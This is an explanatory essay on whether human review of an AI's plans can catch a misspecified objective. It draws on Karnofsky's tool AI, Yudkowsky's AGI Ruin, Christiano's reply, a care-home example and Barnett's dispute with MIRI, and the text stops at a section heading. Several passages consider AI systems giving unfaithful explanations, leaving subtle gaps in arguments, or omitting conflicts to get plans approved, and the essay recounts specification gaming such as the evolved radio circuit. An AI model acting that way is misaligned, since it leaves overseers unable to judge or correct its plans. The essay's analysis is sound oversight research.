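# Human review of an AI's plans when its values may be misspecified

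## The proposal that people approve an AI's plans

In human review of an AI's plans, an AI system works out how to reach a goal, then describes its plan and the results it predicts without acting on the plan. People read the description and decide whether anyone carries the plan out. This is appealing because nobody is sure how to give a capable AI exactly the right goal, and if the goal is wrong, someone ought to notice a problem with the plan before it does any damage. But reviewers rely on the AI's own description of the plan, and they may not know what to look for.

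*Value misspecification* is a difference between the objective an AI pursues and what the people it serves want. It can occur even when the AI works as designed. For example, a route planner that minimises driving time will send a nervous driver over a mountain pass if that route is fastest, because its objective doesn't take the driver's nerves into account.

U is the *stated objective*, the goal the AI uses to rank plans, whether its designers gave it that goal or it learned it. V is people's *intended values*, meaning what they would want on informed reflection, including things they have never written down. No one has a full description of V, but people consult it imperfectly when they look at an outcome and notice that they object to it.

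### Why a stated objective leaves things out

Nate Soares argues in *The Value Learning Problem* (2015) that the problem can't be solved by writing U out more fully until it matches V. If possible outcomes are described by n variables and U mentions only k of them, an AI that searches for the highest U gives the remaining variables no weight. It will therefore trade away any amount of them for the slightest gain in the ones that count. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Similarly, in linear programming the best solution lies at a corner of the space of possibilities. Soares uses this as an intuition for the general case, and it can't be more than that because most objectives are not linear.

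His main illustration is a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, who suggested training a system to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and then building an AI that brings about as much recognised happiness as possible. The AI would get the highest score by making enormous numbers of cheap animatronic dolls, a flaw that Hibbard later acknowledged. A designer might then require real human beings, but the best remaining plan would be to drug them. If the designer also forbade drugs, the AI would turn to stimulating people's brains directly. Each patch rules out one kind of plan, but the AI still maximises recognised happiness.

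Soares also cites a laboratory case that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported in 2002. They had set an algorithm to evolve an oscillating circuit, and it turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby machines. The solution depended on features of the board that no one had thought relevant, so a reviewer working from a checklist could miss it.

A full statement of V may have to be long. The article *Complexity of value* takes a list of human values by the philosopher William Frankena and argues that they do not reduce to one another and would not fit in one page of computer code. It concedes that proving this would first require a settled theory of what values are. Soares also assumes, without defending it, a stronger thesis from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that value is fragile. On this view, failure on a single dimension, such as respect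 for freedom, could destroy nearly all the worth of an outcome. The case for reviewing plans does not depend on this thesis, because an omission that spoils a fifth of what people care about is also worth catching.

In *The Specification Trap* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Austin Spizzirri gives three reasons why a fixed specification of values falls short. Facts about what people choose do not settle what they ought to choose. Some values, such as liberty and equality, have no common measure, so no single ranking represents them all. And a system that operates at scale changes the world for which its designers wrote the specification. In his example, consent at training time means that a user explicitly approved an action. Later, the assistant may have built up so much trust that users approve things they would otherwise have refused, and the old definition does not distinguish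 the two situations.

Spizzirri limits the claim to specifications that have stopped changing. He thinks a closed specification is often adequate for bounded tools that somebody monitors from outside, and he grants that his argument does not rule out every conceivable workaround. Plan review seems to be one way to keep a specification open, because each verdict can correct it. He doubts this too, since deferring to human judgement on every decision "does not scale". His point about choices also applies to verdicts, because a reviewer may approve a plan out of conviction, haste or misunderstanding, and the record of the approval looks the same in each case.

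### Oracles, and oracles that plan

An *oracle* is an AI that only answers questions. *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's (2014) reading-group notes on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists it alongside the genie and the sovereign. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next one, while a sovereign pursues long-range goals on its own. Either might also have a preview function that describes its actions beforehand, so the questions that plan review raises are not limited to oracles.

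*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explains why an oracle seemed safer to build. Confinement prevents the many kinds of harm an AI could do with access to factories. Building an oracle also requires less agreement about values. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each build different values into an AI that acts, but they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays confined and answers accurately. An oracle can still manipulate the people who talk to it, however, so the paper does not conclude that oracles are safe.

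An oracle does less to avoid disagreement about values when it is asked "What should we do?" A *planning oracle*, also called a tool AI, proposes plans and explains them, leaving people to decide. To put one plan above another, it has to rank them, and the ranking depends on the disputed values.

### Karnofsky's "Google Maps AGI"

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the proposal its best-known form. In 2011, while assessing the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on giving advanced AI safe goals, he discussed it with one of its supporters, the programmer Jaan Tallinn. They published their call and six weeks of follow-up emails as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the label "tool AI" to a discussion of this exchange a few weeks later.

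Tallinn had warned that an ambiguous request to a powerful AI could end in disaster. Karnofsky replied on 15 May that this applied to an AI built to bring about an outcome, and that the AI he proposed would only report. He compared it to Google Maps, which gives the user directions and a picture of the route to a chosen destination but does not drive the car. The user can add a constraint if they dislike the route, or enter a different destination if it leads to the wrong place.

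Three days later he wrote the idea out as a short program for a "Google Maps AGI" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities across all domains). In plain words it runs like this:

1. Build a utility function from the user's request, that is, a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for better.
2. Take each action on a fixed list and predict its outcome from a fixed body of data.
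3. Score the predicted outcome with the utility function, and keep the action with the highest score.
4. Report that action on a display that breaks it into parts and shows predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

Karnofsky thought the program had to outperform people and existing computers only at prediction, and that understanding the request as well as an ordinary person would be enough. The utility function is U, so if the program misunderstands the request in the first step, it applies the same misunderstanding to every action it ranks. Only the user compares U with V, by looking at the display, and then starts the loop again with a better request.

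He called the system safe for a user with good intentions, particularly one willing to accept checks from other people. It would be extremely dangerous if its owner were greedy or malicious, because it would help them get whatever they wanted.

A year later, Karnofsky (2012) made the case more fully in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He distinguished an agent, which calculates which action would maximise some parameter and then executes it, from a tool, which makes the same calculation but summarises it for a person. He saw no reason to expect the tool to deceive people, since a misleading summary would not help it carry out its instructions. He argued that people could examine the tool's reasoning and safely test a utility function before building it into an agent.

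This reflected Karnofsky's conviction that complex plans usually fail without feedback. He imagined an agent whose designers believed they had proved its utility function safe, and supposed that 100 highly able people had checked the proof. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90 percent. He gave no tight argument for that figure, and it is best read as a measure of how little he trusted untested theory. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of part of the essay, took tools to be safer mainly because of increased feedback, which seems the right reading.

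Karnofsky acknowledged that a tool may misinterpret a question, score the options badly and rank the wrong one first. He passed over this quickly, presumably because he expected the user to notice. The comparison with a map makes such mistakes seem easier to spot than they would be in many other plans. A driver already knows the destination and can see on the screen if the route leads to the wrong town. A plan for a hospital system has no such picture, and it may harm something that no one thought to display.

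Tallinn's main doubt was about the prediction function. He called it "a rug" under which the design swept every potential problem, because anything able to predict so well would itself be a very powerful AI. He also expected Karnofsky to have difficulty showing that its computations had no side effects. Karnofsky answered that people estimate the consequences of an action without performing it, and that a program could do the same. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, used the term "planning Oracle" for such systems and listed four parts of the loop that still lacked an explanation.

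Karnofsky later became less confident in the tool approach. He had guessed that the distinction between tools and agents explained why so few AI experts worried about the goals of advanced systems, but he gave up that guess in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016). *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, his longer account, adds technical reasons. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, seemed to make effective agents easier to build than effective tools. Combining it with deep learning also made it extremely hard to see how a program arrives at its answers. He still saw some potential in tools, but he saw a greater risk than before that the approach would prove infeasible. The loss of transparency is the more serious problem for plan review, because the 2012 case relied on people being able to look into the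 calculation.

### An invented example: care for the elderly

In a hypothetical case, a regional government asks a planning oracle to organise care for its elderly residents. Its officials have supplied a U that counts survival, pain and cost, but omits the residents' say over their own day, including when they get up, what they eat, whether they go out and who visits. The officials took this so much for granted that they never wrote it down.

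The plan with the highest U moves people out of their homes into monitored housing with fixed routines. Sensors detect falls within minutes, staff hand out medicines on schedule, and one kitchen serves everyone dinner at half past five. Russell's remark about extreme values applies here. Each exception to the routine takes staff time, which costs money, and adds nothing to U, so the plan with the highest U has no exceptions.

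Such a plan can go wrong in three ways. The AI may predict wrongly, for instance by failing to foresee that the sensors will miss falls or that the move will shorten lives. It may report dishonestly, leaving out locked doors that it predicted. Or it may predict well and report truthfully but still put this plan first because it ranks plans by the wrong values. Karnofsky drew part of this distinction in 2012, when he separated errors in an AI's values from errors in its model of the world.

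The concern here is an AI that ranks plans by the wrong values. This error is hard to catch because an auditor could verify every forecast and every sentence of the AI's account without finding a false statement. Bad prediction and dishonest reporting matter when they hide the wrong ranking. For example, a reviewer will not learn from the AI that residents will stop going out if the AI fails to foresee this or conceals it.

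A third letter describes the reviewer's position. S is the *approval score*: how good a plan looks to the reviewer after reading the AI's account of it. For a plan p and an account r, the AI chooses p by U(p), the reviewer responds with S(p, r), and the residents live with V(p). Only S depends on the account. These scores out of 100 are as invented as the rest of the example:

| Plan | U | V | S, if the account covers survival, pain and cost | S, if it also describes a resident's day |
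|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored housing | 90 | 40 | 85 | 45 |
| Visits to people's own homes | 80 | 75 | 78 | 76 |

The shorter account contains nothing untrue, and the reviewer approves the housing plan after reading it. The longer account includes a *mismatch report*, the part of an AI's explanation that describes where its plan may conflict with intended values. After reading that account, the reviewer reverses their order of preference. Review can correct a misspecified objective only when, as here, the reviewer's preferences (S) follow the intended values (V) at a point where the AI's objective (U) departs from them.

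### The five steps of a successful review

Before the officials can stop the housing plan because of what it does to the residents' day, somebody has to trace its consequences. The plan specifies monitored housing and staffing ratios, and the loss shows up only in their effects, such as when a woman who has eaten at eight all her life finds the kitchen closed.

Next, the AI has to find the mismatch among thousands of harmless consequences. Grace points out that it can do this only under narrow conditions. A conversation is too short to cover the whole future, so the AI must summarise heavily and direct attention to the details that would bother people. It can do so if it has noticed a feature and is unsure whether people would hate it. If it is wrong about their values and has no indication of where, a preview seems unlikely to help. Soares treats a related problem as open, namely how to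 get a system that learns values from examples to find the dimensions the examples don't cover and ask its operators about them. He can imagine a system that spends a week asking about wind patterns, and asks whether happy-looking people need brains only long after its operators have lost interest.

The AI then has to *report* the mismatch truthfully. This requires a *faithful explanation*, one that gives the considerations that actually produced the answer. If the AI proposed a fixed dinner hour to save on kitchen staff but said it was for residents' health, the explanation would sound reasonable but lead the reviewer to the wrong question.

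People have to *judge* what the report describes. They must recognise that residents lose something when they can no longer choose how to spend their day, and weigh that loss against fewer undetected falls, probably without being residents themselves. If the material is too large or technical for them, they may use *scalable oversight*, a family of methods in which AI helps people judge work they could not judge alone.

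Finally, they have to *act* on the verdict. The officials can refuse the plan, choose the home visits, or revise U and run the search again. If they add only a rule that residents may choose their mealtimes, the next plan can save money by cutting visiting hours instead, just as each patch to Hibbard's objective left another loophole.

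## What a reviewer can trace in a plan

The officials in the care example cannot object to what the housing plan does to residents until they know what it does. A plan lists actions, and most of its consequences are not on the list. How far someone can follow the actions to their consequences depends on what they are trying to find out:

1. Will the steps work, in the sense of producing the result the plan promises?
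2. What else will they cause?
3. Is the result good, side effects included?

A person can know whether a plan will work without knowing what else it will do or whether the result is worth it. A doctor may know that a drug shrinks a tumour but not what it does to the liver, and a patient who knows both still has to decide whether the extra months are worth the nausea. Most of the debate about whether people can check an AI's plans, and most of the evidence, concerns whether the steps will work.

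### Chess moves and proteins

Karnofsky's "Google Maps AGI" ends by reporting the best action to the user. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky considered what users would learn if they asked why that action was best. Suppose Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, recommends a pawn move. The reason is a search tree of billions of possible move sequences. The program stops each sequence at some position before checkmate and scores that position with a rule tuned on millions of games. A person could follow any one branch, but the recommendation depends on the whole tree.

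Yudkowsky also imagined a planning oracle that gives a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. What a protein does depends on how it folds, and nobody can check by hand that this one will fold as the oracle predicts. He concluded that users would have to take such answers on faith.

Reviewers can also test a plan by experiment. They can try the pawn move in a few hundred practice games. A laboratory can make the protein, measure its shape and test it on cells, then on animals and finally on patients. Doctors prescribe some drugs because they passed such trials, without knowing why the drugs work. But a trial takes time, its failures have to be survivable, and it records only what its designers thought to measure. Some plans also work differently at full scale. A pilot of monitored housing in one town reveals little about a region where every other form of care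 has closed.

Yudkowsky expected designers to respond by writing into U that plans must be understandable. He thought other things would then go wrong, and gave an example adapted from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI answers that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient understands the answer perfectly, despairs and commits suicide, so the disease is gone and the cure cost nothing. Even when the requirement works as intended, it forces the AI to discard any cure whose explanation is too long for a person to follow.

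### Yudkowsky's claims in *AGI Ruin*

Ten years later, Yudkowsky generalized the point in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute). In item 29, he argues that people "cannot inspect an AGI's output to determine whether the consequences will be good" because the output takes effect through a real world that they only partly understand.

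Item 30 is narrower and concerns a "pivotal act", Yudkowsky's term for a deed big enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He argues that if people cannot already perform such an act themselves, the AI's plan for it must draw on facts that the AI has worked out and people do not know, so people cannot predict all the plan's results from their own knowledge. He concludes that there is "no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable" and that people could safely use to save the world after checking it.

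Elsewhere in the list he gives an example of lacking the relevant facts. People in the thirteenth century who were shown a correct design for an air conditioner would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physics they didn't know.

Item 29 applies to care homes, but Item 30 does not, because running a care home doesn't require a pivotal act. Item 29 is too strong if it means that inspection never reveals whether consequences will be good. A driver who sees that a route ends in the wrong town has learned something about the consequences of following it. Item 29 is much more plausible as a claim about unfamiliar plans that reviewers have only on paper.

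The argument for item 30 also depends on the word "all". Reviewers don't need to know most of a plan's results, as long as they know the ones that matter to V. They can also learn new facts. A teacher could explain to a medieval engineer that a liquid absorbs heat as it evaporates, and the engineer could confirm it with a wet cloth. Teaching helps only when the explanation is short enough to follow and the teacher is honest. Reviewers who don't know all the results also have to rely on someone else to pick out the ones that matter.

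### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied the same year that the claim about pivotal acts was probably wrong and that Yudkowsky was overconfident in it. He argued that in virtually every field of research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. Physicists can see that general relativity explains the known phenomena far more easily than they could have invented it. It seemed obvious to him that this also holds where the evidence is less objective, as with philosophy papers and ideas about alignment, particularly if they have to come with a convincing justification.

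Several of his examples depend on conditions. Checking software is easier than writing it if the reviewer can run the program, get clear explanations and see good tests. Judging a machine learning paper may require more data than it contains, such as results from an independent replication. A new chip is easy to judge if people can do experiments on it. A reviewer of a plan that nobody has carried out may have the explanations but has nothing to run.

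The comparison also doesn't show how hard checking is. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth guesses that Christiano's real intuition is the stronger claim that checking solutions is generally easy. The difference matters for plan review because a plan that would take people a thousand years to devise could take ten years to check. Checking would then be a hundred times easier than devising the plan, but the officials still couldn't finish by the end of the month.

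Some flaws also escape people who are competent to find them. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem, which holds that four colours are enough for any map. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a gap. Kempe was not trying to hide anything, but an AI that had learned to produce convincing arguments could leave gaps in less noticeable places. Christiano answered that convincing fakes are harder to make than the real thing, and that people can recognise a good argument against a fake more easily than anyone can build such an argument. Using AI debate and critique to help reviewers is based on the same hope.

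### Which answers come with a certificate

Both sides are right about some tasks. Computer science has a precise way to tell which side is right about a given task, at least when people can state the problem exactly. A *certificate* is extra information that lets someone confirm an answer by a short, fixed procedure. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm them with one multiplication.

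A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer to a question x has a certificate w that a checking program C(x, w) accepts in a number of steps that grows no faster than a power of the length of x. Most computer scientists believe that finding a certificate is sometimes much harder than checking it, though nobody has proved this.

A certificate supports exactly one claim. For example, someone who claims to have a 20-move solution to a Rubik's Cube can prove it by making the moves, but this does not prove that no shorter solution exists. According to Yudkowsky, who uses the cube to make a different point, it took about 30 years to prove that 20 moves are enough for every position, and even then there was no practical way to compute the shortest solution for each one.

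Tests offer weaker support, because they cover only the cases that someone tried. A formal proof can cover infinitely many cases, but only if people have first written the claim and everything it depends on in an exact language.

These methods suit the question of whether the steps will work, provided that the promised result is exact. Side effects are harder because of the form of the claim. To show that a plan p is objectionable, a critic needs a single consequence c:

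- p is objectionable if there is some c such that p causes c and c conflicts with V;
- p is acceptable on this count if, for every c that p causes, c does not conflict with V.

One locked door can settle the first statement, but the second covers every consequence, including those nobody has thought of. Mathematicians can prove statements about every odd number because they have exact definitions and exact rules for reasoning about them. Nobody has such definitions or rules for a region with thousands of elderly residents.

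There is no certificate that the result is good, because the checking program C would have to contain V, and nobody has written V down. A computer could confirm a proof that monitored housing has the highest U of any possible plan, but the proof would have no bearing on whether residents should choose when to eat.

Christiano may still be right that judging is easier than producing here. It takes far less skill to notice that one would hate a fixed dinner hour than to design a care system. But noticing this is a reaction to an outcome, which another person cannot confirm by repeating a calculation, and two careful reviewers can disagree about the same outcome.

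### The fusion generator

*The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, by Wentworth (writing as johnswentworth), tells a story in which every step works. Wentworth asks GPT-N, an imagined future language model, for a cheap and simple fusion generator that he could build in his garage. He builds it, finds that it works as promised, and publishes the plans, and soon the whole world has cheap, clean power. He never thinks to ask whether someone could easily turn the design into a bomb, though the model would have told him that they could if he had asked.

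The reviewer in this story was better placed than most reviewers could hope to be. He had a working machine in his garage, which is stronger evidence than any argument on paper. He also had access to a correct answer about the bomb that was short enough for anybody to understand. His review fell short because he tested whether the generator worked but not what else it would make possible. Neither the length of the reasoning nor the honesty of the model was the obstacle.

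A human inventor could make the same mistake, so the story does not show that AI designs are uniquely dangerous. Companies reduce this risk with checklists, safety reviews and "red teams" that look for misuse. These methods rely on people who know roughly what can go wrong with a kind of machine. They become less reliable as designs become less familiar to those people, and an AI's most useful designs would be the unfamiliar ones.

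A reviewer would have to ask about more than the bomb. In the online discussion *what are the known difficulties with this alignment approach*, one participant considers the goal of designing a fusion reactor, with a limit on radiation already included. That limit doesn't cover toxic chemicals, waste heat, magnets strong enough to disturb nearby electronics, or many other hazards. The reply is that people could ask for smaller pieces, such as one auxiliary power system built from a given set of parts, and check each piece.

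This is good engineering practice, and it makes it easier to check whether the steps will work. It would not have saved Wentworth's inventor, because the danger came from what strangers could do with the finished design once he published it. A reviewer who approved each component separately would have had no reason to consider that.

### What happened to 722 mathematics manuscripts

Pure mathematics is the best case for checking an AI's work, because mathematical claims are exact. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, produced by an unreleased model. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (2026).

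Some manuscripts came with formal proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a column on AI and mathematics, reports that about a third of the results had such proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives a figure of about 42 percent of the main results, citing the repository itself. The two figures may count different things, or OpenAI may have added proofs between the two reports, as it had promised.

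OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after publication because of a sign error. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the error invalidated a central argument in one paper and a construction in two others that depended on it. OpenAI revised fourteen more manuscripts. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts with catching the error.

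People had read only a small part of the collection, so the three withdrawals out of 722 don't give an error rate. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expected errors in some proofs, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the majority of proofs, which no computer had checked.

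People can be confident in a result they don't understand if it has a formal proof. One manuscript claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that this proof has a Lean certificate, and that almost no human had yet understood any of the proofs in the release. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the paper so badly written that she needed an AI's help to read it, and its central construction struck her as alien.

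A certificate also covers only the formal text. In September OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) also reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI suggests its models may have found two different proofs. So the result is probably sound, but readers of the paper were reading an argument that the computer had not checked. A plan could have the same defect if a computer verified one version and the officials read another.

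A computer also doesn't check everything that mathematicians care about. All ten results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August, had Lean certificates. Experts then told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper citation. People who know the field have to judge whether a result is new and whether it is important.

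Formal checking has become much faster. Quanta Magazine describes how the AI company Anthropic used a swarm of AI agents to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September 2026, and reported in November that the same job now took 30 hours. The start-up Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages and which no single person had fully understood. Along the way, it reported 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

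This strongly supports Christiano's view in mathematics, and it weakens any general claim that people cannot confirm what they could not have worked out themselves. It is much weaker support for his view about plans, because it depends on exact statements and rules of proof, which Lean can check without anyone judging whether the mathematics is worth having.

Research in machine learning is closer to an ordinary plan, because a study can run without errors and still fail to answer its question. Suppose an AI agent writes all the code and runs every experiment for a researcher without a mistake. The researcher could still reject the study for measuring the wrong thing, and wouldn't need a certificate to do so.

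That judgement would come from knowing the question well, and officials reviewing a new kind of care system would not have that knowledge. A reviewer can also reject a study after finding one serious fault, but has to trust that there are none before approving it.

### What remains if the predictions can be trusted

People often act on predictions they could not derive. A sailor trusts a tide table without calculating the pull of the moon, because the tables have been right before. Officials could come to trust an AI's forecasts in the same way, by comparing its past predictions about falls, costs and staff shortages with what happened. The comparison would cover only recorded outcomes, and the trust would be weaker for a plan unlike any earlier one.

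Suppose, though, that the officials have good reason to trust the predictions, and that the AI reports them truthfully, which is a separate problem. The officials then have to judge the outcomes the AI describes, but they no longer have to work out the housing plan's consequences themselves.

A reviewer can easily follow each consequence of the plan on its own. One kitchen serves everybody, so dinner has to be early enough for the staff to clear up before their shift ends. A man who finishes work at six can then no longer eat with his mother, so he visits at weekends instead. None of these steps is harder than those people think through when planning a family holiday.

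Tracing the chains is difficult because there are so many of them. If the plan has 400 provisions, there are 79,800 pairs that might affect each other, as the kitchen's hours and the visiting rules do. At five minutes a pair, one official would need 6,650 hours, or more than three years of full-time work, to check every pair, and that doesn't include combinations of three provisions.

If the AI's predictions are trustworthy, the officials can skip this and ask what an ordinary Tuesday will be like for the woman who is used to eating at eight. The AI predicts that she will eat at half past five with people she did not choose, and see her son on Sundays. An official who has never run a care home can understand this prediction and object to the outcome.

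But the officials have to think of the question. They omitted the residents' say over their own day from U, and they may well omit it from their questions too. If they ask only about falls, medicines and costs, the AI's answers will be accurate and will all favour the housing plan. The woman's dinner will come up only if the AI mentions it unasked.

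## Whether an AI can know where its objective is wrong

To mention the woman's dinner unasked, the AI would have to recognise that people care about it, even though its stated objective (U) gives mealtimes no weight. This seems to defeat the purpose of a mismatch report. The officials need the AI's help because they can't write down everything they value. But the AI can point out what U has left out only if it knows their values, and if it knows them that well, the officials could apparently have it pursue those values instead.

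### Why reporting scores does not help

In the comments on Karnofsky's 2012 essay, a reader asked what a tool AI's summary would contain when the task was more general than finding a driving route. The AI could report each option's expected utility, the average utility of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. But the reader pointed out that this hardly helps people who suspect the utility function is wrong.

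In the care example, the officials would learn only that monitored housing scores higher than home visits. A breakdown of the scores would show how much survival, pain and cost each contributed, but it would leave out the residents' say over their day. Margins of error wouldn't help either, because they would show how unsure the AI was about falls and costs, not whether those were the right things to count.

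The AI could instead describe the consequences in ordinary language, but it would have to choose which ones to describe. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky roughly translated the mathematics such a system would need as "increase the correspondence between the user's belief about relevant consequences and reality". An AI that used U to decide which consequences were relevant would describe falls at length without mentioning dinner.

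Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in *Tools versus agents*. He expected that if designers wrote an objective definition of a good summary and forgot something, such as human autonomy or the value of dealing with genuine equals, the AI would ruthlessly suppress whatever they had left out. He added that designers can't use a tool AI to choose the definition, because they would again have to rely on summaries that might omit something.

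### A report built from two rankings

The AI needs a source of information other than U about what people want. Let H be the AI's prediction of how informed people would rate the outcome of a plan. H is an estimate of people's intended values (V) and can be wrong.

An AI can learn H without anyone writing it down. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, which Matthew Barnett (2023) quotes in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, compares the task to recognising cats in pictures. Programmers can't write a rule for recognising cats, but they can build a system that learns to do it from examples. Similarly, an AI could learn H from surveys, novels, family letters and complaints about care homes.

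With both scores, the AI could produce a mismatch report as follows:

1. Score every candidate plan with U and with H.
2. Find pairs of plans, p and q, that the two scores rank in opposite order, so that U(p) > U(q) but H(p) < H(q).
3. Set aside pairs whose H scores differ by less than the usual error in H.
4. For each remaining pair, change p into q one provision at a time and record which changes raise H while lowering U or leaving it alone.
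5. Describe those provisions to the reviewer, starting with the largest differences in H.

Researchers have built algorithms that do parts of this in much simpler settings. Here is how it might look for the care plan, with invented scores:

| Plan | U | H |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored housing, fixed hours | 90 | 45 |
| Monitored housing, residents choose their hours | 84 | 70 |
| Visits to people's own homes | 80 | 72 |
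| Monitored housing, fixed hours, fewer night staff | 70 | 35 |

The four plans make six pairs, and U and H rank three of them differently. The largest gap in H is between fixed-hours housing and home visits, but those plans differ in so many ways that the officials can learn little from the gap alone. Comparing the two kinds of fully staffed housing is more useful because only the hours differ. The AI can report that fixed hours gain six points on U, all from lower staffing costs, and that people would probably object because residents lose control of their meals, outings and visitors. It can add that U gives this loss no weight.

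The third disagreement is between home visits and housing with chosen hours. Their H scores differ by only two points, so the AI should leave this pair out unless its predictions are unusually accurate.

### Knowing people's values without pursuing them

An AI can predict what people want without being guided by it. A casino may know that a customer wants to stop gambling and use this to decide when to send him a free hotel voucher. Likewise, an AI that ranks plans by U can treat H as just another fact about the world. MIRI's agenda gives evolution as an example. People have learned that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they have not concluded that contraceptives are abhorrent.

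Some evidence points to a similar separation in language models. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites two studies that found a "value-action gap", in which the moral positions models state diverge from the decisions they make. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model with no stable goal could also be inconsistent.

The main reason not to replace U with H is that choosing a plan requires a more accurate H than criticising one does. Suppose each H score in the table could be wrong by 10 points either way. Fixed-hours housing would then score between 35 and 55, and housing with chosen hours between 60 and 80. These ranges don't overlap, so the warning about fixed hours is still justified. But H would be too rough to show whether home visits are better than housing with chosen hours. And if the AI searched millions of plans for the highest H, it would tend to find plans whose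 H scores are too high.

The AI can also raise a concern that it thinks is probably mistaken. If it sees a one-in-five chance that residents would hate the fixed dinner hour, it should ask about it rather than redesign the whole plan around dinner, since an unnecessary question takes an official only a few minutes. The AI still has to limit how many concerns it raises, because a report on all 400 provisions would take about 67 hours to read at ten minutes each, and an official could miss an important warning on page 300.

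This answer to the puzzle works only if H is right in places where U is wrong. If the officials trained H only on their own past decisions, it could easily omit the same things as U, and the report would be nearly empty. Separating what the AI knows from what it pursues also creates a problem. An AI that chose its words to get high-U plans approved would have a reason to leave out the mismatch, so designers would have to make the comparison a fixed part of the program.

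### The dispute over Barnett's argument

In his essay, Barnett asked whether AI systems already had something like H. He compared GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, with what people at MIRI had written about the difficulty of specifying values. He argued that an AI could understand human values without solving the "value identification problem", which requires a function that people can use to find out how good an outcome is, because the AI might lie or stay silent. GPT-4 gave people reasonable answers to ethical questions in plain text, and Barnett thought its judgement was approaching that of an average person.

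He concluded that this part of the problem was easier than MIRI had suggested, and that Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger should now consider alignment somewhat easier than they had. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected AI never to understand them.

According to Barnett, MIRI replies that the hard part was always getting an AI to care about human values. He quotes Soares recalling that people had expected an AI to read Wikipedia, look at some humans and work out what it needed to know about value, "but the hard bit is in making it care". Soares also wrote that most of the problem lies in pointing a powerful AI at any chosen goal. Yudkowsky later added a disclaimer to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay in which a genie grants a wish to get someone's mother out of a building, with disastrous results. One reviewer of Barnett's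 essay says the disclaimer denies that the story is a parable about AI, and finds that denial implausible.

Barnett has good evidence about what MIRI wrote. In a 2017 talk, Soares described the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this fairly realistic for fiction about AI, and his first explanation was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about, which is a problem of specification. Bensinger has also said that he and Yudkowsky didn't predict that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. But MIRI also wrote in its agenda that an AI smart enough to work out the intended goal might still not pursue it. The people at MIRI seem to have expected both problems, and they disagree with Barnett mostly about how much of the difficulty was ever in specification.

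Both sides accept that an AI may know what people value and still pursue something else. In plan review, a mismatch report is meant for that situation. The report also depends on Barnett's further condition, that people can access the AI's knowledge. GPT-4 is encouraging on this point but weak evidence about more capable systems, which may have goals that a frank answer would obstruct. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work that decoded moral categories from a model's internal activity, so people may eventually have a way to access this knowledge besides asking the AI.

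An AI could help even if its moral judgement were only as good as an average person's. The officials are average people, and although they forgot about dinner, they would have objected to the fixed hour if somebody had asked them about it. An AI could apply the same judgement to all 400 provisions, including the ones nobody thought to discuss.

### How well models predict people's judgements

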